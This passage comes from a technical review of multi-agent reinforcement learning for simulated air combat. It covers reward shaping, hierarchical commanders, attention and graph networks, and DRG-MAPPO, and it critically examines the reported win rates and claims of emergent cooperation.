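All these algorithms depend on the reward, and they can fail when it is rare. In a second experiment by Källström and Heintz, two aircraft had to visit three points in a circle with a radius of 20 km. An aircraft earned 50 for each point it visited, and each lost 1 per second. A pair that found nothing in a 300-second episode scored −600. Pairs trained on the full area averaged −587, so they had learned almost nothing. Pairs that started with a radius of 5 km and moved to larger radii in stages reached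 −146.

Shaping tackles the same problem by adding rewards along the way. The safest form rewards changes in a score for the situation, called a potential $\Phi$. This is the form that Kong, Zhou, Yang and colleagues used in their duel:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose an aircraft improves its position from $\Phi = 0$ to $\Phi = 0.5$ and then stays there. With their discount factor of 0.9, it gains 0.45 for the improvement and loses 0.05 at every later step. The discounted total approaches zero, so the aircraft cannot keep collecting points by holding a good position. If the program instead gave it 0.5 at every step, the same behaviour would earn up to 5 points without firing a shot.

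Kong, Zhou, Yang and colleagues cite a proof that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, although it can change which one the agents find. Shaping could therefore help in the three-action game, where committing together and holding back together are both equilibria, but a badly chosen potential could also steer a team towards the worse one.

Many team programs reward good positions at every step, which can favour aggression. Liu and colleagues give an aircraft more reward for pointing at the nearest enemy when it is closer, and the individual penalty for danger starts only when a missile is approaching, so until then the aircraft gains by closing in. Wang and Wang give 10 points for a kill and 30 for a win. Apart from the penalties for a defeat or a draw, their largest penalty is 2 points, so a team loses few points by trading aircraft for kills. Their teams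 lost about two thirds of their aircraft or more, which fits this incentive, though Wang and Wang did not test other rewards.

Individual rewards can also make an aircraft selfish. In an invented example, a wingman can attack a second enemy or guard its lead. Attacking brings a kill 30% of the time, but the lead is lost 50% of the time. Guarding brings no kill and reduces the risk to the lead to 10%. Let a kill be worth 10 and the loss of an aircraft −10. If the wingman gets credit only for its own kills and its own survival, which is not at risk here, attacking earns 3 and guarding 0. For the team, attacking earns 3 − 5 = −2 and guarding −1. With a share $w$ of individual reward and the rest team reward, the wingman attacks when

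$$3w - 2(1-w) > -(1-w), \quad \text{or } w > 0.25$$

A minority share of individual reward is thus enough to pull the wingman away from its lead.

The search task of Källström and Heintz creates a similar incentive to act selfishly. An aircraft gets a reward of 50 for reaching a point, but only if it arrives first. With their discount factor of 0.95, all its future time penalties add up to at most 20, so it gains more by taking a point from a partner than it loses through any delay this causes. A purely shared reward would remove this incentive, but it would also make each aircraft's contribution harder to identify. Neither Källström and Heintz nor Liu and colleagues nor Wang and Wang trained the same team with different shares of individual reward, so how often such conflicts lead to selfish flying is still unknown.

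### MAPPO as the baseline

In 2026, Pierron and Lahire described MAPPO as one of the most reliable and widely used baselines in multi-agent learning. New air-combat methods often build on its central critic and clipped updates. Li and colleagues, for example, add an evolutionary search and a sequence of increasingly difficult opponents, and report faster, steadier learning and more wins than with MAPPO alone. QMIX is also still used, both as a comparison and in later versions with attention. Open simulators, such as the Light Aircraft Game that Sun and Tan cite, make it easier to compare these methods.

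In Liu and colleagues' 2v2 experiment, all the methods performed poorly for the first 800 episodes. Plain MAPPO then fell behind two variants, one with a network for the relations between aircraft and one with a hierarchical policy. The researchers attribute this partly to MAPPO's flat design, in which one network produces both the tactical plan and the manoeuvres.

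## Separating tactical decisions from flying, 2021 to 2025

Several groups had already split the policy into two levels by the time Liu and colleagues blamed MAPPO's weak results on its flat design. The upper level chooses an aircraft's next action, such as attacking a particular opponent or escaping, and the lower level operates the controls to carry it out. The AlphaDogfight runner-up had the same structure, but its upper level made decisions for only one aircraft. In a team, the upper level is also well suited to coordinating the aircraft.

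### What a single network has to learn at once

A flat network has to learn flying and tactics from the same rewards, and at first it can do neither. If an aircraft cannot yet hold a turn, its choice of opponent barely affects the result of the fight, so the network can learn almost nothing from that result about whether the choice was good.

Tactical decisions also come less often than flying decisions. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) simulates aircraft that choose a heading, a speed and whether to fire at every step, while a tactical command lasts about ten steps. In a 400-step fight, each aircraft makes 400 flying decisions but may receive only about 40 tactical commands. The learner then divides the credit for a win among far fewer tactical decisions.

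It also has fewer alternatives to try. The more agile of the two aircraft types in that simulation can choose among 13 headings and nine speeds, and can fire or hold each of two weapons, which makes 468 combinations. The other type has only one weapon, so it has 234 combinations. A team with two of the first type and one of the second has about 51 million joint actions at every step. With four tactical commands per aircraft, the same team has $4^3 = 64$ joint commands.

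Finally, the rewards for attacking and escaping encourage opposite behaviour. A flat network receives a mixture of the two and must learn when each applies, whereas separate lower-level policies can each train on a single reward.

### Options

The usual way to describe such a hierarchy is with options, which are actions that last for more than one step. Pierron and Lahire list three parts:

- The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start.
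- The inner policy $\pi$ picks the control actions while the option runs.
- The termination condition $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option ends in state $s$.

The option "attack opponent A", for example, can start whenever A is still flying. The inner policy steers and decides when to fire. The option ends when A is shot down or a time limit runs out, and then the upper level chooses again.

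Because options last for different lengths of time, the upper level faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions varies. If option $c$ starts in state $s$ and lasts $\tau$ steps, its value under the best later choices is

$$Q(s,c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^{\tau}\max_{c'} Q(s_{t+\tau},c')\right]$$

The sum is the reward the aircraft collects while the current option runs. The last term is the value of the best option available when the current one ends.

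In this equation, the discount still applies at every step. A program can instead discount once per command, which gives distant rewards more weight. Selmonaj and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 at both levels. At that rate, a reward 100 steps away keeps 0.6% of its weight if the program discounts at every step, but 60% if those steps span ten commands and it discounts once per command.

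The designer must also decide how long an option should run. Short options let the aircraft react quickly but bring back many of the problems of a flat policy. Most programs fix a limit in advance. Pierron and Lahire describe an exception by Piao and colleagues (2024), whose program for BVR duels learns when to make a new decision as well as what to do.

### Fourteen manoeuvres with adjustable strength

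In *Multi-agent hierarchical policy gradient for Air Combat Tactics emergence via self-play* (2021), Sun, Piao and colleagues used a hierarchy because flying an aircraft involves both discrete choices, such as which manoeuvre to fly, and continuous quantities, such as how hard to pull. According to Gorton and colleagues, the upper level has 14 outputs that represent basic fighter manoeuvres, and the lower level sets the load factor and speed for the selected manoeuvre.

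Suppose an aircraft in some position could do well with either a hard turn at 7 g or a gentle one at 2 g. A flat network with a single output for load factor may settle near the average, 4.5 g, which suits neither turn. A network that first picks the manoeuvre can learn a separate load factor for each.

With $m$ for the manoeuvre, $u$ for the load factor and speed, and $o$ for the observation, such a policy satisfies

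$$\log \pi(m,u\mid o) = \log \pi_{\text{up}}(m\mid o) + \log \pi_{\text{low}}(u\mid o,m)$$

Policy-gradient methods raise this logarithm for actions that went better than expected. Since it is a sum, one advantage estimate can adjust both levels.

The agents learned BVR missile combat through self-play. Sun and colleagues report that their method beat the best earlier ones in both attack and defence, and that the agents adapted to each other's tactics and developed new ones that "surpass the level of experts".

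The last claim calls for caution. One aim was to depend less on expert knowledge, which is expensive to collect, but the 14 manoeuvres are ones that pilots already fly. The agents could find new sequences, timings and strengths for them, but no manoeuvre outside the list. Gorton and colleagues also count the study among those that use reward shaping to speed up learning and build in doctrine or other knowledge of the field. The agents also had an advantage over human experts, because their simulator, WUKONG, gave them the opponents' positions and used radar only for locking on and guiding missiles, as Pierron and Lahire note. WUKONG is not public, so other groups cannot easily check the result.

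### Choosing a target and a way to fight it

Kong and Zhou, who had earlier applied MADDPG to duels, moved to teams with colleagues in *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-aircraft close-range air combat* (2023, online 2022). They wanted a design that could handle formations of different sizes.

Pierron and Lahire first trained three lower policies, which they call offensive, defensive and aggressive shooting. The policies learned through self-play with a recurrent version of soft actor-critic. Its memory is useful because an opponent could drop out of view of an aircraft's simulated radar, which had a limited cone and a range of 20 nautical miles (37 km).

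The upper level then learned to assign each aircraft a target and one of the three policies. In a 4v4 fight, each aircraft has 4 × 3 = 12 choices, and the team has $12^4 = 20{,}736$ joint choices. Kong and colleagues trained this level with QMIX, so each aircraft compares only its own 12 values. They also added attention so that the network still works when some aircraft are lost. According to Gorton and colleagues, Kong's team also added opponents in stages during training.

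Teammates could exchange information only within 6,000 feet (1.8 km), about a twentieth of the radar range. Two aircraft that start together and fly in opposite directions at 250 metres per second lose contact in less than four seconds. After that, each has to pick its target without information from the other. They can still coordinate if they learned compatible habits in training.

Kong and colleagues report effective cooperation in fights between equal and unequal teams. But QMIX can still have difficulty with risky cooperation at the upper level, because the commands "attack" and "defend" can recreate the three-action game in which it learned to hold back.

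### A commander for every aircraft

Selmonaj and colleagues, from the AI institute IDSIA in Lugano and the Swiss defence technology agency armasuisse, developed their hierarchy over three papers. Pierron and Lahire list the first as BVR work with independent PPO, but the paper covers close combat and uses a critic that receives every agent's observations and actions.

The 2023 version has a fight policy and an escape policy for each of its two aircraft types, and all aircraft of one type share the same networks. The researchers first trained these lower-level policies in 2v2 fights against five levels of increasingly difficult opponents, from stationary targets to a mixture of earlier policies. They then froze the lower-level policies and trained the upper level, called the commander, in 3v3 fights.

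The program runs the commander separately for each aircraft, rather than as a single leader that gives orders to the whole team. The commander's input covers that aircraft, the three nearest opponents and the two nearest teammates. Its output is either "escape" or "attack" with one of the three opponents as the target. Because the input does not include the teammates' current targets and the aircraft exchange no messages, two of them can pick the same opponent, like the lead and wingman who choose without agreeing first.

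A command lasts for about ten steps. It ends early if any aircraft is destroyed or nears the edge of the map, or if either side gets into a good firing position.

The commander improved results for small teams. As teams grew, more fights ended in draws, and wins and losses evened out, which Selmonaj and colleagues would also expect without a commander. They attribute this mainly to the commander seeing only three opponents, but also mention that the opponents switched randomly between fighting and fleeing.

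### Sixteen versions of the commander

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), a longer study of the 2D system, tested whether widening the limited view would help. The study tried every combination of four changes to the commander and tested each of the 16 versions in 1,000 3v3 fights. Each figure below is the average win rate of the eight versions that share a feature.

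| Feature | With it | With the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearest opponents in view (alternative: three) | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| Commander picks the opponent (alternative: always the nearest) | 56.3% | 48.5% |
| Extra reward for well-timed commands (alternative: none) | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Separate decision for each aircraft (alternative: one decision for the team) | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Commanders that observed all three opponents did worse than those that observed fewer. The larger input and the additional command probably made the task harder to learn, which is roughly how the researchers explain it. The extra information cannot be harmful in itself, because a network could in principle ignore the third opponent. The result weakens the 2023 explanation, at least for small teams.

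Letting the commander choose the opponent raised the win rate by about eight points. This is some of the more direct evidence that target selection is worth learning. Even so, most versions chose the nearest opponent most often.

The best version won 63.7% of its fights and lost 16.2%. It decided separately for each aircraft, the arrangement Selmonaj and colleagues prefer. On average, though, versions that made one decision for the whole team won more often, and the best of these won 60.6%. With 1,000 fights per version, a gap of up to four points could be chance, even before counting differences between training runs. The stronger argument for separate decisions is that a network deciding for the whole team has a fixed number of inputs, so it suits only one team size, and it needs everyone's observations during the fight.

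The opponents had the same fight and escape policies and the same ammunition, but they chose between the policies at random, picking fight about three times as often as escape. The test therefore isolates the value of tactical decisions well. But random choice is a weak baseline, because an aircraft may flee when it could win. When the opponents always fought, the commander's win rate fell to near 50% and its losses rose.

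The researchers also tested the commander with other team sizes without retraining it. It won more than half of its fights from 2v2 to 5v5, with more draws as the teams grew. Wins, losses and draws were fairly balanced when it was outnumbered 2 to 4 or 3 to 5. For 10v10 and 15v15 fights, the researchers doubled the time limit to 1,000 steps. Most of these fights still ended in draws, but the commander's teams won more often than they lost.

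A flat network trained on the combined fight and escape rewards never reached the level that the fight policy had attained halfway through its training. However, the flat network trained only against scripted opponents and skipped the easier levels. Skipping them also hurt the fight policy in a separate test, so some of the gap is due to the curriculum rather than the hierarchy.

### Individual and shared rewards

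The extended study also compared individual and shared rewards, which few air combat researchers had done with the same team. In the individual version, an aircraft earned points only for its own kills and lost points for its own mistakes. In the shared version, it also received half of its teammates' rewards:

$$R_i^{\text{shared}} = R_i + 0.5\sum_{k \ne i} R_k$$

Individual rewards gave the best results in 2v2 fights against scripted opponents, and shared rewards gave the worst. With shared rewards, the stronger aircraft type received more reward during training and the weaker type received less. Selmonaj and colleagues suspect that the weaker aircraft became "lazy" because it was rewarded for its partner's success.

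This is evidence that unclear credit can do more damage than selfishness, but only for a task where the aircraft mostly need to fight well individually. Individual rewards should do the most harm when one aircraft must give up kills to guard the other, which this task did not require.

A third version also penalised an aircraft when its own teammate shot it down. This reduced friendly fire but led to more draws, so the researchers kept the original reward. A pilot flying with these agents might well prefer more draws to a higher risk of being shot down by a teammate.

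Aircraft using the escape policy survived longer when trained with penalties alone than when they were also rewarded for keeping their distance. The reward was 0.1 points per step beyond 13 km, so twenty such steps earned 2 points, enough to cancel the penalty for being shot down.

### Three dimensions and mixed teams

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the group's paper from October 2025, moves the hierarchy to JSBSim. Each team mixes F-16s with A-4 Skyhawks, which are slower but handle well at low altitude. Each aircraft is armed only with a gun.

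Each type has its own commander and three lower-level policies. "Engage" is trained to get behind the nearest opponent, "attack" to shoot it down, and "defend" to keep away from it. "Defend" receives a potential-based reward for increasing the distance.

The researchers trained the lower policies in duels, reasoning that information about other aircraft could act as noise and make precise flying harder to learn. This training had four levels, ending with league play against a mixture of earlier policies. The commanders then trained in 3v3 fights with the lower policies frozen. A commander's input covers its own aircraft, its two nearest opponents and its nearest teammate. Each command lasts at most 15 steps of the lower policy, and when one aircraft's command ends, all the commanders choose again.

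The commander no longer picks the target, although letting it do so had raised the win rate in the 2D study. The lower policies always deal with the nearest opponent, and the commander only decides how each aircraft should behave towards that opponent.

For training, the researchers adapted Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), a relative of PPO, to teams. With $\rho$, $\hat{A}$ and $\epsilon$ as in PPO's formula, SPO maximises the average of

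$$\rho\,\hat{A} - \frac{|\hat{A}|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2$$

PPO stops raising a good action's ratio once it passes the limit, whereas SPO moves the ratio back towards $1+\epsilon$, which is 1.25 with the setting used here. For a bad action, SPO's target is 0.75.

The table shows the share of 1,000 fights that each method won.

| | 3v3 | 5v5 | 10v10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy with SPO | 90% | 87% | 83% |
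| Hierarchy with PPO | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| Flat network with SPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The flat network lost at least 94% of its fights at every size, even though it received the full state. This result does not isolate the benefit of the hierarchy, because the flat network also had no curriculum, league play or pre-trained flying skills, and it faced strong opponents from the start. The researchers chose this comparison instead of removing the parts one at a time. A fairer test would give a flat network the same sequence of opponents and the same total training time.

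The hierarchy performed much better with large teams in 3D than in 2D, where most 10v10 fights were draws. This may reflect the test conditions as well as better coordination. The time limit in the 3D tests was ten times that of the training fights, because the larger battles otherwise ended mostly in draws. The gun also had an 80% chance of destroying an aircraft in its firing zone at each simulation step. The opponents again picked their lower policies at random, this time choosing attack 70% of the time.

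### The limits of a fixed menu

The hierarchy can save a lot of training time because its flying skills can be reused. *Coordinated Strategies* reports that the first level of a lower policy took about 10 hours to train on a 32-core processor, and each later level and each commander took up to 30. If each of these had taken the full 30 hours, the six lower policies would have needed 600 hours in total and the two commanders 60. A new mission that needs the same flying skills would then require only about a tenth of the training time, because only the commanders would need retraining.

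The drawback is that the team can do only what the available commands allow. The three Swiss papers include no command to hold a formation or guard a teammate, and in the 3D version the lower policies do not even receive information about teammates. Of the three main forms of cooperation, the commands cover at most target coordination, which the 3D version leaves to the nearest-opponent rule. Teams can still benefit from good timing, for example if one aircraft defends while another attacks, but the commands do not cover a free fighter's main duties.

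A longer list of commands allows more tactics but is harder to learn to use. Four aircraft with three commands each have 81 possible combinations of commands, while four with Sun and colleagues' 14 manoeuvres have 38,416. The Swiss researchers kept their list short, arguing that simple and robust manoeuvres matter more than variety in real engagements. They have also proposed more specific commands, such as defending a position.

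Weak lower policies can also distort what the upper level learns. In the 2D study, the escape policy kept all its aircraft alive in just over half of the 3v3 fights against the strongest fight policy, and less often in larger fights. The best commander ordered an escape only 12.9% of the time. This may be because fighting was usually the better choice or because the escape policy was too poor to be worth using, and the win rates are consistent with both. Training the commander for longer would not fix a poor escape policy, because the lower policies no longer change. *Coordinated Strategies* acknowledges that fixed controllers may adapt badly to new situations.

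The commanders also plan only for the short term. The 2D simulator typically advances 0.1 seconds per step, so a command lasts about a second. The 3D simulator advances 0.01 seconds per step, so a 15-step command lasts only 0.15 seconds if the lower policy acts at each step. At that rate, the commander is closer to switching between flying styles than to planning an engagement, although it can repeat a command for as long as it remains useful.

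### What the commands reveal

A hierarchy produces a record of decisions that people can read. A sequence such as "attack, attack, defend" shows tactics more clearly than a list of stick movements. The record can also show how commanders with similar win rates differ in their tactics. In the 3D study's 3v3 fights, the commander trained with SPO won 90% of the time and the one trained with PPO won 88%, but the SPO commander chose "attack" in 76% of cases and the PPO commander in only 56%. The PPO commander chose "engage" twice as often as the SPO commander. As teams grew to 10v10, the SPO commander attacked slightly less often and the PPO commander slightly more.

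These labels describe the command, which is not always what the aircraft does. When Selmonaj and colleagues replayed some of the 2D fights, they found aircraft running away under the fight policy, even though the recorded command was "attack". This happened, for example, when their team clearly outnumbered the opponents. They considered it a failure, probably due to too little training in uneven fights.

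Knowing the command also doesn't explain why the commander chose it. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) review methods for explaining multi-agent policies and adapt several to simulated air combat. They argue that military users need such explanations to trust the agents and check their tactics against human ones, and that the explanations could also help train personnel. A study by Selmonaj and Antonucci on the same subject won the best-paper award at a NATO modelling and simulation symposium, according to SUPSI, the Swiss university of applied sciences that helps run their institute.

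One possible analysis relates each command to the conditions in which the commander gives it, such as the distance and angle to an opponent. *Coordinated Strategies* points to the group's earlier explainability work as a model for this analysis but does not perform it for the 3D commanders.

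## Learning whom to attend to and who does what, 2022 to 2026

The Swiss commanders always receive information about the same number of aircraft, however many are flying. Since 2022, several groups have built networks that accept any number of aircraft and learn which ones matter at a given moment. Some of these networks also learn to give teammates different roles.

### When the number of aircraft changes

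An ordinary neural network needs a fixed-length list of inputs, each with a fixed meaning, so a network built for four enemies has no input for a fifth. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *AI Copilots Set to Engage the Future of Air Combat* (2024), the laboratory avoided this limit by giving its AI copilot, VIPR, a network that accepts a variable number of entities. VIPR assists a human pilot and can also fly several uncrewed teammates.

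The order of the list is also a problem, because the network has to learn that all 24 possible orders of four enemies describe the same situation.

| Remedy | What the network receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest aircraft only | A fixed number of the closest aircraft | It has no information about the rest |
| Padding with zeros | Enough places for the largest team, with zeros in the empty ones | The largest team size is fixed in advance |
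| Attention | A list of any length, combined into a weighted average | The average can hide how many aircraft there are |
| Graph of aircraft | Aircraft plus the links between them | A missing link can hide a relationship that matters |

Including only the nearest aircraft in the input takes little computation, and the Swiss commanders did better when they observed two opponents than when they observed three. But in a 10v10 fight, a commander that observes three opponents has no information about the other seven. The input also changes abruptly when two enemies at almost the same distance swap ranks, although the situation has hardly changed.

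Padding avoids leaving anyone out, but Cohen and colleagues found that networks needed more examples as the number of possible placeholders grew. Designers can combine padding with attention, as *MSMAR-RL* (Zhao, 2025) does for a varying set of obstacles in a high-speed pursuit. The network then uses a mask to skip the placeholders.

### One attention step with numbers

Attention starts with three short lists of numbers. The aircraft that is deciding produces a query $q$ from its own state, and every aircraft $j$ in the list has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The network learns how to calculate all three. It compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values:

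$$w_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad z = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. In an invented example with $d = 4$, the lead's query is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the list contains two enemies and a wingman. For simplicity, each value is a single number.

| | Key | $q\cdot k$ | Divided by $\sqrt{4}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
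| Enemy A | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 66.5% | 6 |
| Enemy B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 24.5% | 2 |
| Wingman | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 9.0% | −1 |

The output is about 4.39, most of it from enemy A. If A leaves the fight, the same formula gives B 73% of the weight and the wingman 27%, and the output drops to 1.19. Nobody has to retrain the network or fill A's place. Reordering the rows doesn't change the output.

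Empty places need a mask because a row of zeros has a score of 0, the same as the wingman, so five unmasked empty rows would together take 31% of the weight. Averaging can also hide the number of enemies. If every enemy in the list has the same value, the output is the same for two enemies as for ten, unless the network receives the count separately.

Large teams also require more computation. When every aircraft attends to itself and every other aircraft, each attention step uses 16 weights in a 2v2 fight and 900 in a 15v15 fight.

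Air combat researchers have used attention for different purposes. Kong and colleagues added it to QMIX to cope with losses during a fight. Wang, Mal and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Air Combat Decision-making Based on Battlefield Attention Information*, used it to try to make a model scale and transfer to other scenarios. *Maneuver Decision Making for Multi-aircraft Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning* adds attention to PPO to speed up training and tests it in 3v3 fights. Faster training in 3v3 doesn't show that the policy would work with other team sizes.

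### Graphs of relationships

A graph represents aircraft as nodes and the relationships between them as links. A graph neural network updates each node by combining its numbers with those of its neighbours. Suppose a red aircraft threatens the wingman, and the wingman supports the lead. After one update, the wingman's node contains information about the threat. After two updates, the lead's node does too, even without a direct link between the lead and the red aircraft.

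The number of possible links between aircraft grows quickly, from 28 pairs in a 4v4 fight to 435 in a 15v15. To simplify the problem, Han, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Relationship Graph Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Aircraft Air Combat*, use a program that first translates the situation into symbols and then builds a graph that concentrates on the most important combat relationships. They report useful patterns of collaboration and better results than earlier methods in WUKONG, the closed simulator that Sun and colleagues also used.

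Building a graph is easier in WUKONG because the agents know their opponents' positions. With realistic radar, a link to an enemy would disappear whenever the team lost track of that enemy, and choosing the most important relationships would be harder if some were unknown.

Several of the same researchers continued the work in *Complex relationship graph abstraction for autonomous air combat collaboration* (Piao, Han and colleagues, 2023). They combined a graph network with expert knowledge to find which relationships, such as siege or support, are key. The aircraft then communicate their intentions and decide jointly. They report a "relative winning rate" of at least 67.4% against other methods. If this is the share of decided fights won, it means about two wins for every loss.

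Huo, Wang and Han (2025) applied graph neural networks to close-range missile combat in *Autonomous air combat decision making via graph neural networks and reinforcement learning*. Pierron and Lahire list the method as GraphZero-PPO, trained with self-play in a custom simulator without radar. They describe both this method and Han and colleagues' method as ways to capture the relations among teammates and opponents. Neither Huo's group nor Han and colleagues have released their code, so others cannot easily replace the graph with a simpler input to measure the graph's contribution.

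### Expert rules that propose tasks

Andre Kuroswiski, a fighter pilot in the Brazilian Air Force, and two colleagues used attention to choose among tasks instead of aircraft. Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro (2024), in *Attention-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three parts:

1. A task generator, written with expert knowledge, lists the tasks that make sense at this moment. Each comes with a few numbers, such as a distance and a direction.
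2. An attention network compares the tasks and gives each one a score.
3. A converter turns the chosen task into an action, again using expert rules.

This lets the number of possible choices vary, as well as the number of inputs. If a fourth enemy appears, the generator adds a task to the list and the network scores it, whereas a network with separate outputs for attacking enemies 1, 2 and 3 has no output for attacking the fourth.

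The researchers first tested the design on two standard problems unrelated to air combat. In one, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. The design's best average score was −7.23, compared with −8.67 for the best of seven standard algorithms and −27.1 for random actions. A policy trained with three agents also worked with 6, 9, 12 and 15, and did better than a standard algorithm retrained for each size.

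In the other problem, agents with a limited view had to catch moving prey together. The new method scored 673.7 and the standard one 633.6, but the confidence intervals overlap. With the field of view reduced from 7×7 to 5×5 squares, the new policy scored 587.3 without retraining, while the standard method scored 491.0 even after retraining.

The new agents' advantage may not come entirely from attention, because they had a converter that already handled movement, while the standard algorithms had to learn it. The researchers did not test the expert tasks with an ordinary network, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the whole design. They also left the standard algorithms at their default settings, and three of the seven, including MAPPO and QMIX, failed to learn an effective policy.

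Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro (2025), in *Enhancing BVR Air Combat Agent Development With Attention-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, applied attention to beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat. Rules generate the candidate manoeuvres, and a network trained with an improved form of deep Q-learning picks one. They report that this method trained more efficiently and produced more capable agents than PPO, DDPG and soft actor-critic in single-agent and team scenarios.

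The team can still do only what the tasks allow, just as agents in a hierarchy can choose only from a fixed set of options. Kuroswiski and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 paper that the choice of tasks can limit what the agents learn, and that tailoring tasks to each problem is not always feasible. But their method makes the expert's contribution easy to find and change, which could help an instructor who wants agents to follow doctrine.

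### DRG-MAPPO: a graph, roles and a hint about targets

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues presented DRG-MAPPO, which combines attention over a graph with learned roles. They argue that earlier graph methods mostly covered only links between friendly aircraft or kept the graph static. One method they discuss, from Hu, Pan and colleagues' *Graph Neural Network-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent UAV Confrontation* (2025), uses a graph network to process what drones observe.

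In DRG-MAPPO, each aircraft builds its own graph at every step. The graph represents the aircraft with 10 numbers, each teammate with 6, each detected enemy with 7 and each incoming missile with 5. The program pads the shorter lists with zeros and adds a learned code for each object's type, so the network can distinguish a teammate from a missile.

Every node then attends to every other, so this "graph attention" is the same calculation as in the worked example, repeated for each node. Any selection of relationships happens through the weights, not in advance as in Han and colleagues' graph. The result is an updated description of the aircraft, an average over its whole graph, and a further average over the team.

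An upper-level policy uses these summaries to choose a role, such as "leader" or "supporter". The aircraft keeps the role for a fixed number of steps $T_{\text{role}}$:

$$r_i^t = \begin{cases} \text{a new draw from the role policy} & \text{if } t \text{ is a multiple of } T_{\text{role}} \\ r_i^{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A lower-level policy receives the role with the summaries and chooses one of 12 manoeuvring or firing commands, which an autopilot carries out. Both levels train together with PPO's clipped updates, whereas in the Swiss hierarchy, the researchers froze the lower level before training the upper one.

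Liu and colleagues say that holding roles makes an aircraft behave more consistently, helps its teammate anticipate what it will do, and leaves the upper level fewer decisions to learn. But it also slows reactions. If the leader is lost just after a draw, the supporter keeps supporting until the next one. The Swiss commanders avoid this delay because the loss of any aircraft ends their current command.

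The roles begin as numbered categories, and the training objective neither defines a leader nor requires the two aircraft to take different roles. Each aircraft draws its role separately, so if both have the same probability $p$ of becoming leader, they end up with different roles at most half the time, as with the lead and wingman who choose targets without agreeing first. Differences in position can make the two probabilities unequal, since the inputs include each aircraft's coordinates.

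The last part is an auxiliary task, an extra exercise that trains the shared attention network. For each aircraft $i$, the network must predict which enemy $j$ a handwritten formula would put first. The formula gives priority to the lowest score:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = d_{ij} - \alpha_1 L^{\text{own}}_{ij} + \alpha_2 L^{\text{enemy}}_{ij} - \alpha_3 M_j$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance, the two $L$ terms are 1 or 0 depending on radar locks, and $M_j$ is the number of friendly missiles already tracking the enemy. The weights $\alpha$ determine how much each term counts. Suppose enemy A is 30 km away and enemy B is 35 km away, there are no radar locks, a friendly missile is tracking B, and $\alpha_3$ is 10. A scores 30 and B scores 25, so the correct answer is B because its score is lower, even though a teammate may already be attacking it.

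### What the 87% measures

Liu and colleagues tested DRG-MAPPO only in 2v2 BVR fights, in an area of 200 by 100 km. Each fight lasted at most 800 seconds, and the team with more survivors at the end won. A team could therefore win by shooting down one aircraft and then avoiding losses until time ran out.

The reported 87% win rate is the highest reached during 2,500 training episodes. A peak tends to overstate a policy's strength because it includes some luck. If a policy that truly wins 80% of its fights were measured 25 times over 100 fights each, its best measurement would be about 88%.

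A separate tournament is more informative. The researchers had all the trained methods fight each other, with 200 fights per pair, and DRG-MAPPO came out ahead of every alternative, winning 69.9% on average. This is good evidence that the policy did not merely exploit its training opponent, although the other methods had all trained for the same scenario. The tournament also cannot show how much the result would change if the researchers retrained each method.

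The researchers removed parts of the method in turn and plotted the training win rates. They conclude that the graph, the roles, the auxiliary task and the fixed role interval all help, but they do not state how much each one contributes.

Comparisons with other methods fill part of this gap. MAPPO with graph attention beat plain MAPPO in training, which supports the attention network. As evidence for the hierarchy, Liu and colleagues cite the result of HAPPO, which they describe as using hierarchical decomposition. But the name usually stands for heterogeneous-agent PPO, which trains separate policies one after another and has no upper level. *A cognitive synergetic hierarchical framework for UAV swarm combat via speculative inference* also uses HAPPO as a baseline, but describes it as a classic method for credit assignment in mixed groups. If Liu and colleagues used heterogeneous-agent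 PPO, its result provides no evidence about hierarchy.

The network would need new input and output layers and more training to handle larger teams, such as in 4v4. Attention can handle more aircraft, but the auxiliary task has one output per enemy, and each aircraft is identified by its position in a list as long as the team. The policy also receives a conventional observation and a description of the full state along with the graph. Liu and colleagues leave larger fights to future work.

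### Did the cooperation emerge?

Liu and colleagues write that cooperative behaviours such as focus-fire, in which both aircraft attack the same enemy, emerge although they are "not explicitly rewarded". The reward does indeed have no term for a shared target, but they designed the auxiliary task to encourage focus-fire, and its formula favours enemies that friendly missiles are already tracking. They also credit this task with guiding the aircraft in one example of focus-fire.

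The behaviour is not fully scripted either. The target prediction affects the policy that chooses commands only by changing the attention network they share. The individual reward sometimes works against focus-fire, because an aircraft earns points for facing its nearest enemy, which may not be the one its partner is attacking. Aircraft could also learn focus-fire from the shared reward for kills, without any hint, if two attackers succeed more often than one. The behaviour would be better described as encouraged by design and refined by training than as emergent.

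Researchers could separate these influences by training the same network with $\alpha_3 = 0$, which removes the preference for enemies under attack but keeps the rest of the auxiliary task, and then counting how often both aircraft fire at the same enemy. In a 2v2 fight, two aircraft that choose targets at random will pick the same one half the time, so a few replays are weak evidence.

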